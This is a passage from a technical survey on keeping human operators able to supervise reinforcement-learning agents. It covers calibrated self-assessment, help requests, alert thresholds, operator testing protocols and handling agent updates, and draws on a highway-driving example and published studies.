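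Neither check can reveal a blind spot like the one in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ambulance example, because the agent observes a large vehicle, as its model predicted. A test of fit can also miss a rare error, since a model can fit thousands of ordinary movements well and still be wrong about the one that ends in a crash. The reply therefore covers only errors that appear in the agent's observations early enough to act on.

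Comparing reports with real results gives stronger protection. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for outcome reports. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. In the leftmost lane, where the agent succeeds 70% of the time, a report of 98% scores 0.70 × 0.02² + 0.30 × 0.98² = 0.29, and a correct report of 70% scores 0.21. The scores averaged over all four lanes are closer, at 0.087 and 0.067, so the evaluator should calculate the score for each region separately to make the fault easier to find.

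In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model to correct a robot's first assessment. In a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task, the second model calibrated confidence as well as existing methods did. It also separated successes from failures very well, even when the first assessment was much worse at this. But training such a model presumably requires runs with known results, and these may not include the situations that matter later. If the agent's live confidence is 98% in a region where its measured success rate is 70%, the operator should go by the measured rate, unless conditions have clearly changed since the evaluator measured it.

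### Learning competence from people

A robot can also learn from people's responses where it is competent, without simulating the future. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with four levels of autonomy: a human performs the action, or the robot performs it with prior approval, under supervision, or alone. The system uses approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how people will respond in each situation, then chooses the level with the lowest expected cost.

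If people's responses in one situation seem random, the system looks for a missing variable. For example, a robot might get permission to open a closed door only half the time. Once its description of a door includes size, the robot may find that people always let it open light doors and never heavy ones. In a simulated delivery task, a system that could add variables this way identified the ones the human used and operated more efficiently than a system that could not. But it can add only variables that its sensors already provide, so it could not learn about ambulances from a sensor that detects only vehicle size.

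Basich and colleagues define competence by what people permit the robot to do, not by what it can do. If an operator wrongly took over in the second lane, the system would learn to treat the agent as incompetent there. It would then ask for help in that lane, which could reinforce the operator's mistake.

Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, ask a person directly. Their robot searches for people with a camera. A neural network converts each view into a list of numbers, and the software finds the distance D to the most similar place the robot has seen before. The probability that the current place is familiar is

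e^(−D²/S²),

where the researchers set S so that a typical pair of similar places gets 0.5. At twice that distance, the probability falls to 0.06. If the place is unfamiliar, the robot asks whether it is competent there and applies the answer to similar places.

In recordings from an office building, a person confirmed that the robot could detect people in a corridor, and the software applied this to the other corridors. In a laboratory, furniture hid people from view, and after one question the software recorded that the robot was not competent there. The demonstration was of image recognition and included no reinforcement learning or user study. For a driving agent, the software would need more than one answer, because the leftmost lane looks much the same in the 70% of trips that succeed as in the 30% that fail.

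### Learning when to request help

Asking for help is useful only if the person can improve the outcome. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in deciding when a robot should ask. The robot explores tunnels and similar terrain, and an operator can help by marking a point for it to drive to. A network learns from recorded missions when to request help and how to predict the robot's progress with and without an intervention. This resembles the takeover rule, which compares the agent with the human.

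The rewards used in training only partly reflect that comparison. If a request leads to an intervention and any progress, the system earns at least 6 points, but it earns only 1 for progress without a request. It could therefore gain by asking for help it didn't need. To check whether interventions made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. On average, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with one, so the help was useful in general, though not necessarily every time.

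They first compared the learned requests with a fixed rule in simulation. The rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. A model based on 27 real operators generated the interventions, with 50 runs each for experts and novices.

| | Experts, fixed rule | Experts, learned requests | Novices, fixed rule | Novices, learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
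| Area explored (m²) | 199 | 232 | 190 | 217 |
| Time to recover after a request (s) | 71 | 29 | 101 | 41 |
| Area explored per request (m²) | 8.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 16.7 |

The learned requests helped both experts and novices, and novices with learned requests explored more area than experts with the fixed rule. Much of the improvement came from considering the situation, since a simpler learning method that did this but ignored the later consequences of a request reached 224 m² with experts and 206 m² with novices. These results probably overstate the benefit with real people, because the simulated operators responded immediately and the researchers had used the same operator model to generate some of the training data.

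Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions while also checking objects that the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

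With the learned requests, the robot explored significantly more and people reported significantly less workload than in either of the other conditions, but trust did not differ significantly. The share of successful requests may make the learned system look better than it is, because a request counted as successful if progress followed before the next one, and fewer requests left more time for progress. The study also doesn't show whether real experts benefit. Its participants often noticed trouble when the robot stopped or slowed down. A stationary robot can usually wait for help, but someone operating a car on a motorway needs the warning before anything visible goes wrong.

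### Choosing an alert threshold

Earlier alerts give the operator more time, but more of them are false, even if the agent's reported confidence is perfectly accurate. Suppose the agent reports a 96% chance of success at the start of each of 1,000 trips, so it would fail on 40 of them, and its confidence changes gradually during each trip. If the operator gets an alert when confidence falls to 80%, every trip that ends in failure triggers one. One in five of the trips with an alert fails, so there are 200 alerts, and 160 of them are false. At a threshold of t, the number of alerts is 40/(1 − t).

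The table uses the scores from the lane example. A timely takeover raises the score of a trip that would have failed from 0 to 0.90. A takeover after a false alarm lowers the score from 1 to 0.90, and a late takeover lowers it by 0.05. The counts of timely warnings are invented.

| Alert when confidence falls to | Alerts | False alarms | Timely warnings | Late warnings | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
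| 90% | 400 | 360 | 38 | 2 | −1.9 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 34 | 6 | +14.3 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 16 | 24 | +9.2 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 4 | 36 | +0.8 |

At the 90% threshold, the harm from false alarms cancels the benefit of timely warnings. The earlier 90% rule didn't account for the option of waiting, and on many trips the danger passes. At 20%, four in five alerts are justified, but most come too late. If a failed trip counted as −4, missing a failure would be much worse. The 80% threshold would still be the best of the four, but 90% would be better than 50%.

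Operators must also respond to the alerts. At the 80% threshold, four alerts in five are false, and people may start to ignore them. If they ignored half at random, the improvement would fall from 14.3 to about 7.2, which is less than the 9.2 they would get at the 50% threshold by responding to every alert. An evaluator therefore has to measure how people respond at each threshold before choosing one. The threshold may also have to differ between regions, because an operator needs more notice in dense traffic than on an empty road.

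## Testing what the operator has learned

Clips, lessons and written rules need testing on people just as alerts do, because they are useful only if people supervise the agent better afterwards. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the agent's next action, predict how often it will succeed in each region, decide when to take over, or say how much they trust the agent. The same training can prepare people well for one of these tests and badly for another.

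### What each test can show

| The operator is asked to | A good result shows that the operator | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| predict the next action | can anticipate what the agent does in that situation | the action will end well |
| predict success by region | knows where the agent is weak | he or she will recognise the region in time and can do better |
| decide when to take over | acts on the knowledge when it counts | the same decisions would be right at a different cost |
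| state trust or confidence | is willing to rely on the agent, or feels sure of an answer | the trust or confidence is justified |

Takeover decisions are the test most like the operator's job, but a wrong decision can have several causes. The operator may not know that the leftmost lane is risky, may fail to notice that the car is in it, or may overrate their own driving. The other tests help tell these causes apart.

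To score predictions of success, let region j account for a share uⱼ of trips. The agent's success rate there is pⱼ, and the operator's estimate of it is bⱼ. The mean squared error is

E = Σⱼ uⱼ(bⱼ − pⱼ)².

The evaluator can only estimate pⱼ. With 50 runs in each lane of the running example, even an operator who knew the true rates would have an average error of about 0.0013 instead of 0, because the measured rates vary by chance.

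Takeovers need two rates, because an operator can go wrong in two directions:

H = takeovers where a takeover pays / all situations where a takeover pays,

F = takeovers where a takeover does not pay / all situations where a takeover does not pay.

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Lost team value combines them with what each mistake costs. If aⱼ is the expected score when the agent keeps control, kⱼ the expected score after a takeover and its cost, and dⱼ the expected score of the operator's actual choices, then

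L = Σⱼ uⱼ[ max(aⱼ, kⱼ) − dⱼ ].

In the lane example, a missed takeover costs 0.20 on a quarter of trips and a needless one costs 0.08 on the other three quarters, so

L = 0.05(1 − H) + 0.06F.

The share of correct decisions does not show this difference. An operator who never takes over decides correctly on 75% of trips, and so does one who takes over in the leftmost lane and one other lane, but the first loses 0.05 per trip and the second only 0.02.

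Evaluators can check an operator's confidence in particular answers against how often those answers are right, because people who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. They can score these confidence reports with the Brier score, as they do an agent's. They can't check an operator's stated trust in an agent this way, because it has no correct value.

### Two operators in four lanes

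Suppose two operators have finished their training and know that taking over is worthwhile wherever the agent succeeds in under 90% of trips. Operator A expects the agent to succeed in 91% of trips in all four lanes. Operator B expects it to succeed in 45% of trips in the leftmost lane and 92% in the other three. The true rates are 70% in the leftmost lane and 98% in the others.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
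|---|---|---|
| Squared error, leftmost lane | 0.21² = 0.0441 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Squared error, each other lane | 0.07² = 0.0049 | 0.06² = 0.0036 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0147 | 0.0183 |
| Hit rate | 0 | 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 0 |
| Team value | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Operator A has the more accurate estimates but never takes over. Operator B badly underrates the agent in the leftmost lane, but the estimate is on the correct side of 90%, so B takes over exactly where doing so helps. An evaluator who compared two training methods by squared error alone would choose the method that produced operator A.

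The squared error is still useful because the takeover test measures decisions only at the takeover penalty the evaluator chose. Accurate estimates of success remain useful when that penalty changes. Suppose it rises from 0.05 to 0.30, perhaps because each operator now supervises several cars. A takeover is then worth 0.65, so the agent should keep control even in the leftmost lane. Operator A would now be right to leave the agent in control there, but operator B, who expects it to succeed 45% of the time in that lane, would still take over and lose 0.0125 per trip on average.

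### Predicting the next action

Many studies score people's predictions of the agent's next action as right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that this works badly when the agent has many possible actions. They had 86 people predict an agent's moves on a board of 36 squares, where a random guess is right 3% of the time. If nearly everyone is wrong about a move, or nearly everyone is right, the test cannot separate people who understand the agent from people who don't.

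They propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own values or its ranking of the actions. A simple version with Q-values would score a guess g, when the agent chose action a, as

[ Q(s, g) − minᵦ Q(s, b) ] / [ Q(s, a) − minᵦ Q(s, b) ],

where b runs over all the available actions. Take the invented case in which the car ahead brakes hard and the next lane is free. Braking was worth 8.0, changing lane 7.7 and continuing 0.5. If the car brakes, someone who predicted a lane change gets 0.96 and someone who predicted that it would continue gets 0. This is fairer than marking both wrong.

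But the credit is only as accurate as the agent's estimates, which may be poor exactly where the operator is needed. In the leftmost lane with a short gap ahead, the agent valued continuing and braking equally, at 8.1. An operator who predicted braking would get full credit while the car drove on into the gap. Credit in a takeover test would be better based on the measured results of each action.

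Predictions also vary from one situation to the next, and may not match other signs of understanding. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested 124 students, none of whom had studied AI. In a simple strategy game, an agent controlled a tank and chose which of up to four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target, gave a reason, and then saw the agent's choice. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps of what had influenced the agent, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent estimated for each action, and a fourth saw both.

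Afterwards, every participant described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). Yet at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst of the four groups, and the group with none predicted best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, each object's allegiance and the enemies' health. People who saw the reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only the maps.

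The explanations helped at other decisions. Most people were surprised that the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, and 77% predicted wrongly at one such decision. Of the 19 who were right, 13 had seen the reward bars. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation were right. Anderson and colleagues note that averaging over all these situations would have cancelled out the differences. They also found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, although people saw the correct answer every time.

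Participants could get full marks for their written description of the agent without knowing where it fails. They only had to state that it acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight people showed that they had noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars. An operator could have ignored the flaw, because it lay in the agent's predictions and the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend when it had another option. Still, the low number suggests that general questions about how an agent works will reveal little about what people know of its faults.

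### When prediction and trust point the wrong way

A test can also mislead by changing what people pay attention to. People asked to predict an AI's decision have to study the AI, but people making their own decision may hardly look at its explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. In both, a simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right 75% of the time. In the prediction task, 183 people said what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

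The explanation was either a set of four plates that the AI considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants saw each type for half of the questions.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task, correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task, trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task, trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task, correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
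| Decision task, correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI whose explanations showed similar plates more in the prediction task and less in the decision task, and both differences were significant. Their stated preferences reversed in the same way. In the decision task, they missed more errors with the version they trusted more. The prediction task did not reveal this, because people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations.

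Overruling the AI resembles taking over from an agent. With similar plates, people overruled 63% of the AI's wrong recommendations (hits) and 22% of its correct ones (false alarms). With ingredients, they overruled 48% and 19%. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients, no better than accepting every recommendation. Similar plates would be clearly better where missing an error does more harm than making a needless correction, as is usually the case in driving.

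Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results. However, participants judged separate photographs and did not have to notice in time that a decision was needed. The gap between what people can predict when asked and what they do may well be wider on the road, where an operator must also watch the traffic.

Asking people to think aloud can change what they do. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most participants did in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely. Pausing a driving simulator every minute to ask for a prediction could likewise make the operator more attentive than usual.

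For a Washington State University thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson had 232 people answer questions about two agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw video summaries made with an altered version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, explanations built from data about the agents' play, or both. The questions covered the agents' next moves, the regions important to their play, the risks they faced and their overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, though which explanation helped more depended on the context. People's reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with how well they did, and Pierson recommends measuring the two separately. The original HIGHLIGHTS clips had likewise improved people's choices without raising their confidence.

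Trust ratings can still help explain behaviour. If operators know the agent's success rate in each region but rarely take over, a high trust rating suggests that they discount what they have learned. But a rise in trust is an improvement only for operators who had relied on the agent too little, and an average rating across all regions can't show which operators had done so.

### When people step in, and how well they do

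The lane example assumes that an operator who takes over succeeds in 95% of trips. Recordings of real takeovers give reason to check this. For their work on *Q-OIL*, a method for training robots with human help, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. The recordings cover about 200,000 steps. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates, V* and Q*, to judge when people took over and what they did next.

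If people took over in response to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have been worse at those moments than at others. They were about equally good, compared with the best available action. What differed was the robot's recent progress,

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ),

the change in value over the last k steps. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. A rule based on progress identified 61% of the interventions in recordings held back for testing, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on single bad actions identified 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. Progress is therefore the better predictor, but most of its predictions were still false alarms. The result may also partly reflect the task people had, which was to intervene when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress.

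Waiting for a stall before taking over makes sense with a robot arm that fumbles with an object, since losing a few seconds does little harm. It is dangerous with a car, because a car that accelerates into a short gap doesn't slow down before it crashes. An evaluator should therefore include failures that come without a visible slowdown, and should count a takeover as a hit only if the operator can still prevent the failure at that point.

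The corrections themselves were often poor. The researchers divided the number of steps to the goal after a given action by the number after the best action. The average was 3.16 for people's interventions and 1.91 for their demonstrations, where 1 is perfect. They also measured how far each takeover advanced the task per step:

(1/k) log_γ [ V*(sₜ) / V*(sₜ₊ₖ) ],

where k is now the length of the takeover and γ is the discount factor. The only reward comes at the goal, so V* is roughly γ raised to the number of steps remaining. The formula therefore gives the number of steps saved for each step taken, and expert control scores 1. Of the takeovers, 83.0% scored below 1, and 30.1% left the robot further from its goal than before. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

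These figures probably understate what the people could do. They steered with a device that allowed only four kinds of movement and watched the arm through two camera views. The robot was still learning, so it would have got into awkward positions more often than a fully trained agent. The reference policy may also have undervalued good solutions that differed from its own, such as grasping an object from the other side. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a takeover at the right moment will bring a good result.

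In the leftmost lane, the agent succeeds in 70% of trips and a takeover carries a 5-point penalty, so taking over helps only if the human then succeeds in more than 75%. A driver who succeeds in 95% of trips when driving from the start may do much worse after taking over mid-manoeuvre. If the success rate after a takeover were 72%, an operator with a perfect hit rate would lower the team value, and more training about the lane would make things worse.

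The same recordings could make early tests cheaper. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls, and used it to rank six methods of training robots. The ranking exactly matched the one obtained with four real people. Rankings from simulated supervisors that intervened at random or after a single bad action matched less closely. An evaluator could use such a program to discard poor alert designs before recruiting anyone. The program can't replace a test of what people have learned, because its rule for intervening doesn't depend on any teaching.

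### A protocol for a sound test

The following procedure tests training for the highway agent, but would suit other agents with small changes.

1. **Measure both drivers.** Run the agent from new start states in every region. Recruit people who already know the task, here licensed drivers who have practised in the simulator, and measure how well each of them drives without the agent and after a sudden takeover.
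2. **Assign people at random.** One group gets the training under test. The other watches random clips of the agent for the same length of time. Both groups get the same instructions and the agent's average success rate.
3. **Use unseen situations from every region.** Include the lanes where the agent does well, since false alarms can happen only there.
4. **Let people take over live, at a cost.** Pay them according to the team score, for example 100 points for each successful trip minus 5 for each takeover.
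5. **Ask questions afterwards.** Once the driving is over, ask for the agent's success rate in each lane and how sure the person is of each answer.
6. **Test again later.** Use new situations, after a gap as long as operators will typically go between training and use.

The evaluator needs the comparison with random clips because people learn something from watching any recording. It would also be useful to add a third group that reads only the written rule about the leftmost lane. If this group does as well as the group with the full training, the evaluator can replace the training with the written rule.

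Without the penalty in step 4, taking over on every trip would score 0.95, compared with 0.91 for never taking over, so a lesson that merely frightened people into always taking over would seem to have worked. With the penalty, taking over on every trip scores 0.90, slightly less than never taking over.

Scoring operators by how their trips turn out would add a lot of noise. If an operator never takes over, luck alone gives their average score over 20 trips a standard deviation of 0.064, which is more than the 0.05 they could gain by knowing about the leftmost lane. The evaluator can reduce this noise by scoring each decision by its expected result. When an operator takes over, the simulator saves the state, and the evaluator later runs the agent from that state many times to estimate how often it would have failed. The score for taking over comes from the operator's success rates measured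 in step 1. These rates differ between operators, so the right decision can differ too. For example, an operator who succeeds in only 74% of trips after a takeover should leave the agent in control even in the leftmost lane.

If the test has the same mix of lanes as real use, 40 trips will include about ten in the leftmost lane. An operator who takes over on eight of those ten has a hit rate of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.94. That interval is narrow enough for comparing groups but too wide for certifying a single operator. Adding more trips in that lane would narrow it, but operators may then notice that the agent fails often and start taking over everywhere. The evaluator would also need to weight each lane's results by its share of real trips.

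Operators also learn during the live trips. An operator who sees the agent crash in the leftmost lane on the third trip may take over there on the fourth, regardless of what the training covered. The evaluator should therefore report the first one or two trips in each region separately, since they are the best evidence of what operators had learned before the live trips.

Group size depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, and about 140 per group for a benefit of a third of a standard deviation.

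### Common faults in published studies

Most studies of policy summaries ask people to pick the better of two agents, predict an action or say what they would do, without having them actually take over from the agent. Studies that do address takeovers may give away part of the answer in the question, as Menkes and colleagues did when they asked people to choose between two scenes.

A test score also means little until the evaluator compares it with the score a person could get by giving the same answer every time. For example, the participants in Frost and colleagues' study might have scored higher by always predicting failure.

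Comparison groups are often too weak. Some studies compare a good summary with a deliberately poor one, or give one group three times as much instruction as the other. Groups are also often small. With 12 people in each, as in one of the critical-states experiments, a difference must exceed about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few kinds of training could have an effect that large.

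Participants are usually online workers or students who are new to the task and take the test minutes after training. Novices may be worse than real operators at judging danger, or they may be quicker to accept what the clips suggest because they have no habits to unlearn. Testing only novices cannot show which is true. Studies that avoid one of these faults tend to have another. Conlon and colleagues let people take control of a robot, with a penalty for doing so, but tested them in a single session. Narayan tested people again a day later, but only on predicting routes.

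## Keeping the operator's knowledge correct when the agent changes

A test measures an operator's knowledge of only one version of the agent. Developers retrain agents to correct known weaknesses, but retraining may also cause failures in situations the agent used to handle well. An operator who passed the test last month could then distrust the new version where it has improved and rely on it where it now fails.

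### An update that helps the agent and harms the team

Suppose developers retrain the highway agent to handle the leftmost lane. Its success rate rises from 70% to 98% in that lane, falls from 98% to 80% in the second lane from the left, and stays at 98% in the other two. The agent's average success rate without an operator rises from 91% to 93.5%, so anyone who looked only at the average would release the update. A trip under human control is still worth 0.90.

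| After the update, the operator takes over | Leftmost lane | Second lane | Other two lanes | Team value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the leftmost lane, as before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.915 |
| never | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.935 |
| in both lanes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| only in the second lane | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

An operator with the old knowledge loses 0.08 on each trip in the leftmost lane by taking over needlessly, and 0.10 on each trip in the second lane by failing to take over. Team value falls from 0.96 to 0.915, which is lower than the agent would score alone. Correcting the operator's knowledge restores it to 0.96. The update therefore brings no benefit even to a well-informed team, and the developers would do better to fix the second lane before releasing it.

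Retraining can make an agent worse in one region while improving it in another because its neural network uses the same parameters in every state. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) demonstrates this in an environment with two states. A small error in the agent's parameter makes the agent visit the first state more often. Learning there increases the error, and the agent forgets how to reach the second state and stay in it. If the highway agent were retrained mostly on trips in the leftmost lane, its driving elsewhere could deteriorate similarly.

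A nearly constant average can hide such changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) reports tests of π₀, a robot policy that learned mainly by imitation. Further ordinary training raised its total from 77 to 78 successes in 100 scenes. The policy improved on three of the ten tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer (from 4 successes in 10 to 8), and got worse on four, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl (from 5 to 3). With ten scenes per task, chance could explain any one of these changes. A policy trained with a different method succeeded in 88 scenes but failed in eight where the policy with further ordinary training had succeeded.

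### Training for compatibility

In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still lower the performance of the team. They call an update compatible if the new version gets right what the old one got right, and measure this as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. The researchers therefore penalized new errors by counting the new version's loss a second time, with weight λ, on cases the old version got right. A higher λ makes the update more compatible but usually somewhat less accurate.

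Their classifiers always give the same answer for the same case, but a driving agent's result also depends on chance, which makes the measure unreliable. If the results of trips within a lane are independent, the updated highway agent succeeds on 93.2% of the trips that the old one completed, while the old agent succeeds on only 92.6% of those trips when run again. The update would therefore score as more compatible than no update.

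Regional success rates avoid this problem. Developers could choose the version with the highest value of

Σⱼ uⱼpⱼ′ − λ Σⱼ uⱼ max(pⱼ − pⱼ′, 0),

where uⱼ is region j's share of trips, and pⱼ and pⱼ′ are the old and new success rates. The example update adds 0.025 to the average but loses 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045 in the second lane, so developers would reject it if λ exceeded about 0.56.

Compatibility protects the operator from new failures but does not remove needless takeovers, so someone still has to withdraw the rules that an update makes outdated. If an update raised the agent's reliability in the leftmost lane to 98% and changed nothing else, an operator who kept taking over there would get a team value of 0.96 instead of the 0.98 from leaving the agent alone.

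### Clips of situations where two versions disagree

Showing the operator a fresh summary of the new agent may not reveal what has changed. HIGHLIGHTS selects each agent's most important moments separately, and two versions may act alike in those moments while differing elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that looks for the differences directly. They designed it for choosing between agents, but it also suits two versions of one agent:

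1. Run one agent, the leader, and ask the other at every step which action it would take.
2. Where the actions differ, let the second agent continue by itself for h steps and record the result.
3. Return it to the point of disagreement and carry on following the leader.
4. Repeat everything with the roles reversed, since the leader determines which states the pair reaches.

Many disagreements make no difference, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right. The algorithm therefore ranks them by how far apart the agents end up. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because two agents may use different scales. The value V of a state is the sum of both agents' highest rescaled Q-values there, and the importance of a disagreement is

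| V(s₁) − V(s₂) |,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents reach after h steps. The algorithm shows the highest-ranked disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

Like HIGHLIGHTS, this ranking depends on the agents' own estimates. Suppose the old version brakes behind a car and the new one accelerates. Both versions value the state after braking at 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The old version values the state after accelerating at 0.4. If the new version also values it at 0.4, the total is 0.8, and the disagreement scores 0.8, the difference between the two totals. If the new version wrongly values that state at 0.9, the total is 1.3 and the score is only 0.3, so the clip may not make the summary. An evaluator can avoid this by running the agent from both end states and ranking disagreements by the difference in measured success.

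In the first user study, 74 people compared three Frogger agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw the disagreement clips picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. The disagreement clips also showed both agents in the same situation, so part of the benefit may come from the display rather than the choice of moments.

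The second study asked 45 people which of two highway agents had more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, the disagreement clips led to significantly more correct answers than the HIGHLIGHTS clips, but mostly because one agent's HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, the disagreement clips led to fewer correct answers on one of the two questions, though the difference was not significant.

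### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested such comparisons on updates that followed people's own feedback. The agent moved through a grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping on lava and 0.1 for each step. The researchers had already trained a small set of policies with different preferences. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its actions, and the software then switched to the policy that agreed best with all their corrections so far. An update could therefore make the agent worse, and participants were told this in the instructions.

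The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group learned only that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

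When the researchers compared the policies by their average score on 18 boards, people who saw the salient contrasts chose correctly significantly more often than people in any other condition. The advantage was greatest for harmful updates, where 72.7% of their choices were correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board. Clips of the feedback board worked better for judging performance on that board alone. The statistical tests seem to treat each judgment as independent, although each person judged up to five updates, so the p-values are probably too small.

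Solomon and colleagues attribute the low score of 42.0% to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The clips may also have misled them. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average across the boards. Some updates therefore helped on the board that people had just watched but made the agent worse on others, and accepting such an update was a reasonable response to the clip.

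At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. Those who had seen salient contrasts chose the agent most often, though the difference was significant only in comparison with random boards. In this group alone, the people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. Ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly between groups, so satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which clips worked.

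An operator needs to see more than one salient contrast between the old and new agents. In the lane example, performance improves by 28 points in the leftmost lane but drops by 18 in the second lane. A method that showed only the largest difference would leave out the new weakness.

### What to do after each update

The evaluator can combine these methods with the measurements and tests of the earlier sections:

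1. **Remeasure every region.** Run both versions from the same start states, including regions that the developers did not mean to change.
2. **List the regions that crossed the takeover threshold.** Include those that became strong enough to leave alone as well as those that became too weak.
3. **Show contrasting clips for these regions alone.** Put the old and new versions side by side, and state the new success rate and what to do.
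4. **Retest the operators.** Use new situations from the changed regions and a few from unchanged ones.

In the lane example, the list has two entries. If the evaluator runs the new version 50 times in the second lane and it succeeds 40 times, the 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.89, which is enough to tell operators to take over there. Confirming that the leftmost lane is now safe will probably take about 100 runs, and operators should keep the old rule until then. The final notice could read: *In the new version, leave the car in control in the leftmost lane. Take over in the second lane from the left, where it failed in about 20 of 100 test trips.*

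The notice has to cancel the old rule as well as add the new one. An operator who learned only the new rule would take over in both lanes, which would give a team value of 0.94. The notice would leave out a region where the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 93%, because the right decision there has not changed. The evaluator should still record the new rate in case the penalty for a takeover changes later.

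Alerts and automatic success checks need retesting too. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision-language model that judged from a camera image whether a robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. The arm sometimes lowered the cube without letting go. The model counted none of 160 such failures as successes when the arm held the cube above the tray's rim, but 148 of 160 when it held the cube below the rim, where the camera could not see the gap under it.

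Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and left a larger share of these failures below the rim. The model, which had not changed, then accepted 50.0% of these failures as successes, up from 31.1%. Undetected failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts because the robot failed far less often. The controller was a simple script with a few adjustable settings, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other robots. Evaluators should still test any monitor on the new version's failures, since a test on the old version's failures could overstate how many it catches. Operators who have learned to spot the old version's failures may also miss a larger share of the new version's.

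### When the environment changes instead

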